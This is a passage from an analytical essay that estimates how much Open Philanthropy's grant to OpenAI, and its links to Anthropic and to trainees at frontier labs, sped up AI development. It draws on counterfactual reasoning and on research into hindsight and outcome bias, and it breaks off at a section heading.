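Moskovitz, who funded the grant, thinks OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere. In a forum discussion of the board seat, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started up without the grant at "effectively 0%". After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019. Alternatively, its original donors might have given more. He hoped the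 grant had slowed AI down and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped it up.

One critic replied that most people who worry about the grant think OpenAI would have had less money without it, or would have accepted worse terms from somebody else, not that it would have failed. The critic also asked why OpenAI would give up a board seat if it could get money on better terms. Moskovitz answered that young companies routinely give seats to large investors, and that Altman had been relaxed, more as if he were inviting them to join in than asking for help. If that is right, OpenAI may have wanted Open Philanthropy for something besides its money, such as its reputation.

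Exhibits from Musk's lawsuit make Moskovitz's account more believable. In July 2017, four months after Open Philanthropy announced the grant, Brockman proposed making OpenAI a for-profit from 2018, according to Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*. That September, Shivon Zilis, an aide to Musk, passed on word from Altman that Karnofsky was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had potentially offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit. Her report is second-hand, but it suggests that Open Philanthropy opposed the change that later let OpenAI raise billions.

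It was probably not the main obstacle, though. Musk wanted control of the new company, Brockman and Sutskever would not agree to give it to him permanently, and the talks collapsed. OpenAI might have stayed a nonprofit for another year whatever Karnofsky offered.

The quarrel is also a rough test of how well OpenAI could replace a lost donor. Field reports that Musk's money manager held back Musk's usual quarterly gift of $5 million in August 2017, and that Musk told him to keep holding it back. Those gifts came to $20 million a year, twice Open Philanthropy's instalment. Contributions to OpenAI nevertheless rose by 50% in 2018. Even without the unexplained $20 million pledge, OpenAI raised almost $30 million that year, only slightly less than in 2017. This is good evidence that OpenAI could find money when it needed to, although Musk kept giving some support and Open Philanthropy's own payments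 helped fill the gap.

Raising money from investors instead would have been harder. In February 2018 OpenAI's leaders still didn't know whether to rely on donations, sell shares or sell digital tokens privately, according to an email from Zilis quoted by PC Gamer. In its term sheet that summer, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". According to Fortune (2026), the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla eventually invested $50 million at a valuation of $1 billion, his largest first investment, and sent his own backers a letter of apology because he realised "how foolhardy this looks".

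Moskovitz is probably right that OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner, but it might have raised less from them because it would have had less to show. By the start of 2018, OpenAI had a program that could beat the best players of the video game Dota 2 one against one, but its robot hand and its victory over a strong human team came later that year. Raising money sooner and raising less of it would have had opposite effects on the speed of AI development.

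### Drawing balls from an urn

Another critic in the discussion with Moskovitz argued that $30 million could matter even to a lab that was sure to survive. Research at the frontier is unpredictable, so the critic compared it to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing the winning ball, a model so impressive that investors rush in. More money buys more draws:

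- 30 draws, with no other funding: 1 − 0.99³⁰ = 26%
- 100 draws: 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%
- 130 draws: 1 − 0.99¹³⁰ = 73%

If the grant were OpenAI's only money, it would create a 26% chance of a breakthrough. If other donors had already funded 100 draws, the grant would raise the chance by slightly less than 10 percentage points. OpenAI was close to the second case, because it raised about $100 million from other donors in its first four years.

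The 1% is invented, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it much. Whatever the chance of winning each draw, adding 30 draws to 100 raises the overall chance of success by at most about 10 percentage points. If the chance per draw is 10%, the first 100 draws are almost certain to succeed, so the grant adds practically nothing. If it is 0.1%, the grant adds less than 3 points.

If rivals had needed a year to fill the gap left by OpenAI missing its breakthrough, AI would have reached a given level a year later. In that case, a 9.5-percentage-point increase in the chance of a breakthrough would speed up AI by about 35 days on average. If rivals had needed only three months, the speedup would be about nine days.

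A participant who had served on the board of Vicarious thought the urn was a bad analogy. Vicarious's investors had responded to an exciting story and modest results along the way. To continue after its donations ran out, OpenAI needed only enough progress to raise another $30 million at some valuation, not a triumph worth $1 billion. The participant also thought OpenAI could have called on its founders' original promise of up to $1 billion. With 1,000 draws from the urn already funded, the grant would have added about a thousandth of a percentage point.

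That last argument is weak, since only about an eighth of the promised money had arrived by the end of 2019. But the point about modest results is good. A lab can show investors an experiment that almost worked, and its researchers can learn from it, whereas every draw from the urn is either a complete success or a complete waste. The urn therefore probably exaggerates what OpenAI would have lost.

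### Reputation and recruits

OpenAI also needed people. When Brockman was putting the lab together, he offered ten leading researchers jobs at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The lab's nonprofit mission was a large part of the attraction. Open Philanthropy had not yet given OpenAI any money, so the lab could recruit without the funder's approval.

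Fowler suspected that the partnership drew people to OpenAI anyway. Another critic thought it had also prevented potentially loud opposition from an intellectually influential community. The critic imagined that community instead persuading people that joining a lab like OpenAI was irresponsible. That is possible, but such a campaign might also have failed or attracted more attention to the lab.

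The defender who had imagined a 0.001% speed-up for the sake of argument thought these recruits had a far larger effect than the money. The defender estimated that people with effective altruist motives who worked at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years, and knew this was higher than most people's estimates. The defender also thought the grant was not responsible for most of them being there.

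Even a small share of such a large effect would matter. If the grant accounted for 1% of a six-month speed-up, it brought AI closer by about two days. If it accounted for 5% of a three-year speed-up, it brought AI closer by about 55 days, more than the urn estimate for the cash. The defender still thought the grant was quite likely Open Philanthropy's best, because of the influence it had bought. Someone who accepts the three-year figure but doubts that the grant bought such influence should reach the opposite conclusion.

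### Safety research that made better products

Because the grant was for general support, it also helped pay for safety research, some of which had commercial uses. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of a model's answers are better and developers train the model to give answers that people would rate highly. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT, which had an estimated 100 million monthly users two months after its launch in November 2022.

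In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He argues that many researchers had thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so somebody had to show that the simple version worked before anyone could study its failures or build something better. He does not think the work hastened dangerous AI much, because developers could get nearly as far by having models imitate good answers, and because somebody else was more certain to develop RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thinks that holding back useful techniques would only delay progress and lead to a more sudden jump later.

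Christiano made a "wild" guess that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI in those years, but not among the top 10. He estimated that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent, and brought powerful AI closer by perhaps a few days. The two estimates agree, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. They also make the defender's figure of three years look too high. A hundred people with Christiano's effect would have sped AI up by about a year, and far fewer than a hundred people at OpenAI can have had both his motives and his influence.

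A critic thought Christiano greatly understated the effect of RLHF. The critic saw it as almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and blamed ChatGPT for a race between Google and Microsoft that brought around $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano gave more of the credit to the free, simple chat window and a stronger underlying model. As they argued, their estimates moved closer together than their tone suggested. Christiano thought powerful AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

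The critic and Christiano also disagreed about whether anyone else would have done it. The critic pointed out that no lab focused mainly on capabilities had set up the method for itself before ChatGPT, except Anthropic, many of whose staff had come from OpenAI. Christiano replied that another team at OpenAI would have done something equally good once language models were worth selling.

Early in 2023 Microsoft released a chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, that became notorious for hostile replies. Microsoft had apparently trained it without RLHF, and the critic took the result as proof that imitation could not produce a chatbot good enough to sell. Another reader thought Microsoft had done a poor job, because some older models trained without RLHF did not share Sydney's faults. Sydney weakens Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF, though one product can't settle the question.

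Christiano conceded two points that help his critics. He said his more ambitious follow-up research mostly didn't work on models as small as GPT-3, so safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and worked on something else in the meantime. He also thought the better argument against people like him was that they had helped to train language models at all.

Very little of this acceleration can be attributed to the grant, since OpenAI already had Christiano and an interest in safety research. If a fifth of the RLHF work would not have happened without the grant, then the grant accounts for a fifth of the acceleration. That is about 11 days if RLHF brought powerful AI eight weeks closer, and less than one day if RLHF brought it four days closer, as Christiano's guess implies.

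### A range for the grant

The $30 million was enough to cover about seven months of OpenAI's spending at the 2018 rate. That is a reasonable upper limit on how long OpenAI would have been delayed if nobody had replaced the money, unless the shortage had caused it to miss a breakthrough altogether.

OpenAI's effect on the field is harder to judge. In 2017 the lab had 600 GPUs to Google Brain's 100,000 and looked negligible. In December 2018 Musk put its chance of being relevant beside Google and DeepMind at 0%. He was wrong, so the lab's size at the time is a poor guide to its effect. Its influence also went beyond its own models. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired away from OpenAI, warned in early 2018 that a lab that published its research but couldn't compete might be helping Google "for free".

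Some illustrative assumptions show how much the answer can vary:

| What happens without the grant | Time OpenAI gained from the grant | Field's gain per month | Share rivals would have supplied | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI turns to investors and scales up six months sooner | −6 months | 0.2 months | 50% | −18 days |
| Other donors replace all the money | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| OpenAI replaces about 70% of it | 2 months | 0.2 months | 50% | 6 days |
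| Nobody replaces any of it | 7 months | 0.5 months | 25% | 80 days |

Recruits could add between zero and about 55 days, though the top of that range depends on the defender's figure of three years. The grant brought powerful AI four to five months closer if every assumption goes against Open Philanthropy, but delayed it slightly if Moskovitz is right.

The grant seems most likely to have sped up AI by a few days to a few weeks. OpenAI had shown it could survive losing a bigger donor's gifts, so it would probably have replaced most of the $30 million, but it was too short of cash in 2017 for the grant to have made no difference. The estimate depends most on how quickly OpenAI could have found other money, and then on how far behind its rivals were. If other labs would have taken another two or three years to build something like GPT-3 or ChatGPT, the estimate would rise towards months.

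The effect of Epoch's grants is harder to estimate. Epoch might have been much smaller without Open Philanthropy's $13 million, so the grants may have changed its work more than the 2017 grant changed OpenAI's. But OpenAI could have hired other mathematicians to write problems like FrontierMath's. Nobody has shown how many days FrontierMath saved, and it could easily have saved none.

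## Grantees and advisers who went on to frontier labs

Some people whom Open Philanthropy had paid, trained or consulted later worked at frontier labs, and critics count their work there as part of the funder's effect. The critics' main example is Anthropic, which Karnofsky's wife and brother-in-law run, and which went public in November 2026 at a record valuation.

Critics can fairly hold a funder responsible only for the difference it made to somebody's career. If a fellowship raises a student's chance of joining a lab from 60% to 70%, it accounts for a tenth of one lab researcher on average, and for less if the lab would otherwise have hired somebody almost as good.

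### Four connections that critics run together

| Connection | Example | What Open Philanthropy provided | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser to the funder | Dario Amodei | Contacts and some standing | The role helped him start a lab |
| Fellow or trainee | People trained by MATS | Part of the cost of training | They would otherwise have done something else |
| Employee of a funded group | Anthropic's founders, while at OpenAI | Part of the employer's budget | The employer could not have replaced the money |
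| Company a donor invested in | Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic | No grant | The funder prompted the investment, and the company needed it |

Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that Amodei was advising it. This is weak evidence that the funder was responsible for his career, because he already worked at OpenAI and an adviser probably influences a funder more than the reverse.

The OpenAI job is a closer tie. Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the donations OpenAI received in its first four years, so it helped fund the organization where Anthropic's founders worked together. It also helped fund Epoch, where Mechanize's founders worked together. But OpenAI could probably have replaced most of Open Philanthropy's money.

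Private investments are the easiest to confuse with grants. *Cari Tuna*, a short TIME profile, refers to "Open Philanthropy's grants and investments" and mentions the $30 million for OpenAI in the same sentence as a 2021 investment in Anthropic. The OpenAI grant was charity that Open Philanthropy's staff had assessed and explained in public, while the Anthropic investment bought shares that could make their owners richer. A critic of Moskovitz can object to both, but only the grant is evidence about hits-based giving.

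A few of the funder's own staff have also moved. Karnofsky and Carlsmith joined Anthropic in 2025, and Jacob Trefethen left to lead the OpenAI Foundation's work on using AI against disease, as Coefficient Giving's chief executive mentioned in Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. These moves are a reason to worry about conflicts of interest, but they can't have done much to start the race, because the labs were already enormous.

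### Counting where trainees went

Open Philanthropy also supported people early in their careers, through its own AI fellowship and programmes such as MATS. If a critic counted how many of them now work at frontier labs, the number would be easy to misread.

The share of former trainees who work at frontier labs, or on capabilities there, doesn't measure what a training programme changed. In a hypothetical programme with 200 former trainees, 40 might work on safety at frontier labs and 10 on capabilities. A critic could correctly report that a quarter of the trainees went to the labs, and the programme could correctly reply that only 5% of trainees work on capabilities.

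To find that out, a researcher could follow the applicants who narrowly missed a place, since they probably had similar abilities and ambitions. Suppose the results looked like this:

| Later work | Trainees | Applicants who narrowly missed | Apparent effect on 200 trainees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety at a frontier lab | 20% | 13% | 14 more people |
| Capabilities at a frontier lab | 5% | 7% | 4 fewer people |
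| Elsewhere | 75% | 80% | 10 fewer people |

In this example, ten former trainees do capabilities research, yet the programme reduced the number of people doing it. With different figures for the applicants who missed out, the same ten people could be evidence of harm. Programmes like these choose able people who already care about AI, and labs want to hire such people, so a high count is to be expected even if the training had no effect.

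The comparison isn't perfect either. Some rejected applicants get into a similar programme, which makes the training look less important than it was. A lab that loses one candidate usually hires another, which the comparison doesn't capture. And if only half of the former trainees answer a survey, it may undercount those who went into capabilities research, because they may be less willing to reply to a safety organisation.

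Job titles are also a poor guide to what people do. RLHF began as safety research and helped make ChatGPT a success. Conversely, there is "a bunch of talent that works on capabilities motivated by safety", Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours. This admission helps the critics, because it means that a programme can lead somebody to build AI by persuading them to care about its dangers.

One published count shows how close Anthropic is to the funder's wider circle. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that in February 2026 nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. They were a very small part of Anthropic, which had 5,300 employees by November. The count also doesn't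 show how many of them came to Anthropic through the movement and how many were drawn to both by fear of AI.

### How Anthropic began

*Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025) reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in late 2020, partly because they thought that under Altman it was becoming too focused on products at the expense of safety research. The New York Times account dates their departure to 2021.

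Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, found in Anthropic's pre-listing filings that the company officially has seven co-founders: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Benjamin Mann has been there since the start and people often call him a co-founder, but he does not belong to the founders' company that controls a special share.

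In May 2021 Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round. Moskovitz, former Google head Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research also invested. Anthropic did not say how much each investor contributed. It promised research on making AI safer and easier to understand. Dario Amodei also said that the company wanted to "build more capable, general, and reliable AI systems", so anyone who read the announcement would have known that the money was not for safety research alone.

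Moskovitz also became a board observer, who may attend meetings but not vote, so he had less formal power there than Karnofsky had at OpenAI. One critic has written that Karnofsky, whose wife was helping to start the company, advised Moskovitz to invest. If so, the investment was less separate from Open Philanthropy than its legal form suggests.

About a year later Anthropic, which then had about 40 employees, raised another $580 million in a round led by Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX later collapsed. FTX put in $500 million, which was 86% of that round and 71% of the $704 million raised across both rounds. Tallinn and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again. Moskovitz's name does not appear in the announcement.

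Bankman-Fried was a prominent effective altruist, which may be why some critics describe all of this funding as coming from one movement. But he was separate from Open Philanthropy, and he invested in Anthropic rather than giving it a grant. The sale of Anthropic shares for $884 million in 2024 helped repay FTX's customers.

### Whether Anthropic needed those investors

Tallinn thinks it did not. In an exchange with a critic, he argued that well-known AI founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him and Moskovitz the company would have turned to venture capitalists from the start, perhaps on better terms. His impression was that the founders didn't want investors who cared mainly about profit to influence their early strategy. He accepted that pointing to investors who shared their values might have helped the founders recruit.

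He has an interest in believing this, but it is plausible for the first round. Schmidt's participation suggests that ordinary technology investors were willing to fund the company. It is less clear who else would have given a company of 40 people $500 million before ChatGPT made investors eager to own part of an AI lab. If any early backer sped Anthropic up a lot, it was probably FTX.

If Tallinn is right that venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic anyway, the early investors did little harm but also deserve little credit for its safety research. They did receive profits that would otherwise have gone to other investors, and Tallinn's policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. He pointed out that this works as a kind of insurance, because his shares are worth most if AI advances quickly, which is also when safety work most needs money.

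The investment is only worthwhile as insurance if it doesn't make the accident more likely. Tallinn agreed that investing can look like approval. That worry made him hesitate before he bought the shares, and he discussed it with Yudkowsky and Soares. His critic suggested that investors with such doubts should publish them beforehand, so that engineers thinking of joining would know what to watch for. Publishing them would have taken little effort and might have reduced the harm from an endorsement, while Anthropic would still have received the money.

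### Karnofsky's move and the stock market listing

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 as a "member of technical staff" and reported to Kaplan. The company did not announce the hire. Mathews and Goldman learned that he was working on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules the company sets itself for handling the risks of more powerful models. Investors valued Anthropic at $60 billion that month, and less than two years later they valued it at 25 times as much.

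Anthropic (2026) filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 1, made the filing public in October and began trading on November 19. It sold shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a listing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed the first day just above $97.

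At the offer price, Daniela Amodei's holding was worth about $20 billion before the cost of exercising her options. It includes about 264,500 options and stock units that belong to her husband, Karnofsky. He has been open about this interest, and it would be unreasonable to dismiss what he says about AI companies because of it, but few people have ever had so much money at stake in an ethical question.

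Moskovitz and Tuna gave up their chance to profit in early 2025, when they moved their stake, now worth billions of dollars, to a nonprofit that their spokesman declined to name. According to the extract in Jacobine (2026), *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, Moskovitz told the New York Times on the day of the listing that they had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and every other frontier lab should slow down. He did not say that he regretted investing. But he was asking the company to stop doing what had made his shares valuable, so it is hard to call the investment a clear success on his own terms.

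### The case that Anthropic is a success

Dario Amodei said at the opening bell that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been part of Anthropic from the start, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Karnofsky gave 80,000 Hours examples of the cheap measures that he hopes rivals will copy. Anthropic has developed classifiers that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and a system called Clio that tracks how people use its models without exposing their private conversations. A responsible lab may also attract better staff, which gives other labs a reason to behave well.

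To show that this makes Anthropic a success, its defenders need examples of rivals adopting a safety measure they would otherwise have skipped or adopted much later. They also need to show that the research depended on Anthropic. When the company announced its first funding round, it listed its team's earlier work, which included interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), learning from human preferences and a well-known paper on safety problems. Some of this research would have continued wherever those people worked, although perhaps with less money and support from managers.

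The other part of the case is wealth. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that the seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, a commitment worth $112 billion at the offer price, and that Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Coefficient Giving has directed about $8 billion since 2014. If 1% of the founders' commitment went to AI safety, that would be $1.1 billion, about as much as Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

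Most of this money hasn't been granted yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring, share prices can fall, and rich people often take years to give much. Some of the money will go to malaria nets, animals or politics. The timing is also a problem for the argument, because if Anthropic has brought dangerous systems a year closer, the field will have a year less to spend the founders' money. Kumar Garg of Renaissance Philanthropy, which matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that spending charitable money well is hard, and a billion dollars can't produce an experienced researcher overnight.

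Anthropic's critics and inspectors could also come to depend on its money. Karnofsky led the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's safety rules, which recommends outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. He has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits best able to do the reviewing. METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, refuses money from AI companies and their executives, while Epoch accepts it from labs, according to Transformer, an outlet whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient Giving of serving Anthropic's interests and refusing to fund her group for that reason. Berger of Coefficient Giving denies that it is "the Anthropic Foundation".

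Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, takes the worry further and argues that independent scrutiny of AI labs now rises and falls with the labs' valuations. If an inspector finds a fault so serious that Anthropic's shares halve, the donors who pay the inspector may have half as much to give. Most inspectors would report the fault anyway, but a field that depends on honest reporting should not be funded with shares in the companies it inspects. Moving to other donors, or selling the shares early and investing the money elsewhere, would remove most of the problem.

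### The case that Anthropic quickened the race

The best evidence that Anthropic is racing comes from people who have worked there. Jacob Coxon, who researched how to train models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" and believed no rival would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Two colleagues who stayed partly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, said developers keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

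In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the company's filing to go public, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that Anthropic's business plan centers on having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it will not slow down unless the whole industry does. It has also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power.

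Many of Anthropic's former allies have turned against it. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Nobel and Turing prize winners signed a statement before the listing that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes its acrimonious split with the safety movement that helped create it. The signatures are poor evidence about whether Anthropic sped up the AI race, because one signatory, Beff Jezos, is a leading voice of a movement that wants AI to go faster and is very unlikely to share the safety researchers' complaint.

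Anthropic's racing hard doesn't prove that it sped up the whole field, because its founders would have been building models somewhere anyway. Their earlier work included GPT-3 and research on how models improve with size. Suppose they would have produced 10 units of progress a year at OpenAI. If they produce 10 at Anthropic and OpenAI hires replacements who produce 7, the split has raised the total from 10 to 17. If OpenAI can't replace them and starting a company cuts their output to 8, the split has lowered the total from 10 to 8. A slowdown is plausible for the first year or two. But Anthropic now has thousands of employees and has raised more than $100 billion, so a slowdown today is hard to believe unless nearly all of those people and that money would otherwise have gone to other labs.

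Karnofsky believes that much of it would have. He rejects the common view that every lab wants to slow down but is afraid to, and thinks most of Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, because winning and recruiting would be easier. Marks's description sounds more like the common view. Both could be right if careful labs race out of fear and careless ones race to win. Anthropic's withdrawal would then not persuade anyone else to stop, but its presence could still make the others hurry. Google reportedly bought much of Mechanize's team to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic in coding, which suggests that rivals do respond to Anthropic.

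The critics therefore have good evidence that Anthropic races and some evidence that it makes others race. Neither they nor Anthropic's defenders have shown whether the harm from the lost time outweighs the good from Anthropic's safety work.

Even if the critics are right about Anthropic, Open Philanthropy's share of the harm looks small. If the company would have started a month later without Moskovitz's money and name, and each month Anthropic lost would have delayed the whole field by a fifth of a month, his investment brought powerful AI about six days closer, before subtracting what rivals would have done anyway. If Tallinn is right that the founders could easily have found other investors, the figure is close to zero. Moskovitz, as the investor, is responsible for any such speedup. To hold Open Philanthropy responsible, a critic would need to show that its staff persuaded him to invest.

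## Whether the outcomes could have been foreseen

A funder deserves blame for a harmful grant only if it could have foreseen the harm. Two biases can distort judgements about whether it could. Hindsight bias makes people overestimate how likely an outcome was beforehand, which may be partly why it now seems obvious that OpenAI would turn commercial and join a race to build powerful AI. Outcome bias makes people judge a decision more harshly because it turned out badly, even when they know exactly what the odds were.

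### How knowing the ending distorts judgement

Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel a short account of a little-known war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the chances of four possible outcomes without knowing how the war ended. Four other groups read the same account with an added sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the real one. In one run, students who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who were told the British had won gave it 57%.

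Fischhoff did the same with a near-riot in Atlanta and two patients in therapy. Each of the 24 endings he reported seemed more likely to the people who had read it, by 10.8 percentage points on average, although most of the reports were false. The ending also changed which facts seemed to matter. The British officers had learned caution only after some sharp defeats, and students who believed the British had won thought this fact was much more important than students who believed the Gurkhas had won. When Fischhoff asked another group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, the gap was still 9.2 points.

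In these experiments, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose a critic today thinks a sensible person in 2017 would have seen a 40% chance of OpenAI joining a commercial race. Halving the odds, from 2:3 to 1:3, lowers that to 25%. This correction is very rough, because students reading about an obscure war differ from experts looking back on their own field.

Later researchers have had mixed results with this design. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replication attempts, lists one success with 890 people and two failures, which seem to come from the same Brazilian project. In that project's *Hindsight Bias*, Seda and colleagues (2025) tested 431 people and found no significant difference between foresight and hindsight. But the case for hindsight bias doesn't depend on one experiment, and *Complexity in simulation-based education* mentions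 a review that found more than 800 articles on it. Some correction is possible. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who already knew an outcome lowered their average estimate from 59% to 49% when asked to judge as in foresight.

Outcome bias has held up better. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students knew the odds, and rated the same choice differently depending on whether the patient lived:

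| Decision | Operation succeeded | Operation failed |
|---|---|---|
| Physician chose heart surgery | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chose heart surgery | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Physician chose liver surgery | 0.45 | −0.30 |
| Patient chose liver surgery | 1.05 | 0.35 |

Baron and Hershey questioned eight students afterwards. Seven said that outcomes should not affect the ratings, though outcomes had affected theirs. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart surgery case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending, and found a larger effect.

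A third experiment is closer to the dispute about grants, because it concerned a precaution that somebody chose not to pay for. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) adapted a real case in which ice on the Buffalo River destroyed a bridge. One group decided whether the city should hire bridge tenders for the coming winter. Two other groups acted as jurors after the accident and heard the same expert testimony. Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023) reports that 24% of the first group wanted the tenders, while 56.9% of the jurors thought the city should have hired them. According to Stetson University's version of the article (2023), a judge had warned some of those jurors about hindsight.

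Baron and Hershey point out, however, that an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when outsiders don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose half of all grant officers are careful and 10% of their grants do harm, while the other half are careless and 30% of theirs do. If a grant does harm, the chance that a careless officer made it rises from 50% to 75%. Open Philanthropy said that it could not convey its full thinking about the OpenAI grant, so outsiders can learn something about that thinking from how the grant turned out. The outcome is weaker evidence the more they can learn from documents of the time.

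### A test of foreseeability

Three questions help to separate a bad decision from bad luck:

1. Had anybody named the harm at the time?
2. Would a reasonable estimate have made it likely enough to matter?
3. Was a better choice open?

In the bridge case, it is hard to blame the city unless somebody had thought of ice, the ice was a serious risk, and the tenders cost less than the damage they could be expected to prevent. The danger doesn't have to be probable, though, if the harm would be large enough.

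Critics have to judge whether the outcomes could have been foreseen using what people knew at the time of the grant. For OpenAI, that means using writings from 2015 to early 2017 and, to a lesser extent, reactions in the weeks after the announcement.

### Warnings about openness

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, its leaders promised to share their work with everyone. Within days, Scott Alexander, a blogger with many readers in AI safety, attacked the idea in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr. Good publishes his discoveries while he is still testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch on an AI without waiting for the tests. He argued that openness would therefore let the most careless person decide how fast AI is developed.

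This was a serious objection to OpenAI's original plan but a poor prediction, because the lab later kept its most capable models to itself and sold access to them. Some of the change was visible by the time of the grant. A commenter on Hoffman's blog wrote in April 2017 that OpenAI was already open in name only, and another said that Brockman and Sutskever had both promised not to release dangerous work.

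Alexander was also less firm by the end of his essay. People in the field had told him that competition was intensifying faster than anyone expected, and he wondered whether OpenAI was a desperate, high-risk attempt to get at least some safety research done. He hoped that its leaders would not skimp on safety and would have a process for deciding which results to withhold. A funder could read that as an argument for putting someone on the board. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that safety researchers disagreed about openness.

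### Warnings about racing

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguished two dangers. Openness might make AI arrive sooner, which would leave less time to prepare. It might also make the race closer, so that no lab could pause without falling behind. A lab that needs six months to build and test controls after the rest of its AI works can take that time and stay ahead if its nearest rival is a year behind. If the rival is three months behind, pausing means giving up the lead to a lab that may be less careful.

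Bostrom thought openness would do more harm by making the race closer than by speeding up AI development. He expected the speedup to be modest and its consequences relatively weak. He was writing about publishing research rather than funding it, but a grant that helps a second lab catch up with the leader also makes the race closer. A critic who considers only how many days the OpenAI grant sped up AI development may therefore be leaving out the larger harm.

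Bostrom also wrote in a footnote that safety research was probably growing faster than capabilities research, which might make slower progress desirable. That was a reason to value delay in 2016. Looking back, Karnofsky thinks people were not doing much with the time they had then. People close to the funder knew the paper, since Bostrom thanked Christiano and Muehlhauser for comments and discussion.

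Hoffman applied the worry about racing to OpenAI itself in April 2017. He thought DeepMind had had a comfortable lead and could have slowed down to check its work if it came close to building something dangerous, but that a credible rival made this harder. Each lab might cut corners because it trusted itself more than the other, which would frighten the other into doing the same.

Several commenters objected that the field had never been a contest between two labs. Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all had large research groups that were older than OpenAI. One commenter thought OpenAI's contribution to the race was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a champion at the board game Go and raised interest across Asia. Hoffman accepted that he might have overrated DeepMind, but noted that Open Philanthropy seemed to share his view of the field. Strengthening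 OpenAI could have changed the race a good deal if it was one of only two labs that mattered. If there were six or more, the grant did less harm, but influence over OpenAI was also worth less.

Hoffman's warning about racing looks accurate today. But neither he nor Alexander predicted that OpenAI would set up a company and sell products, which led it to race so hard. Alexander quoted Altman's claim that OpenAI could do what was best for humanity because it was not a for-profit company, but disputed only other parts of the interview. Fowler's argument that profit would corrupt OpenAI by default may be right, but it does not appear in the best-known criticisms of the time.

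### Warnings about the funder's endorsement

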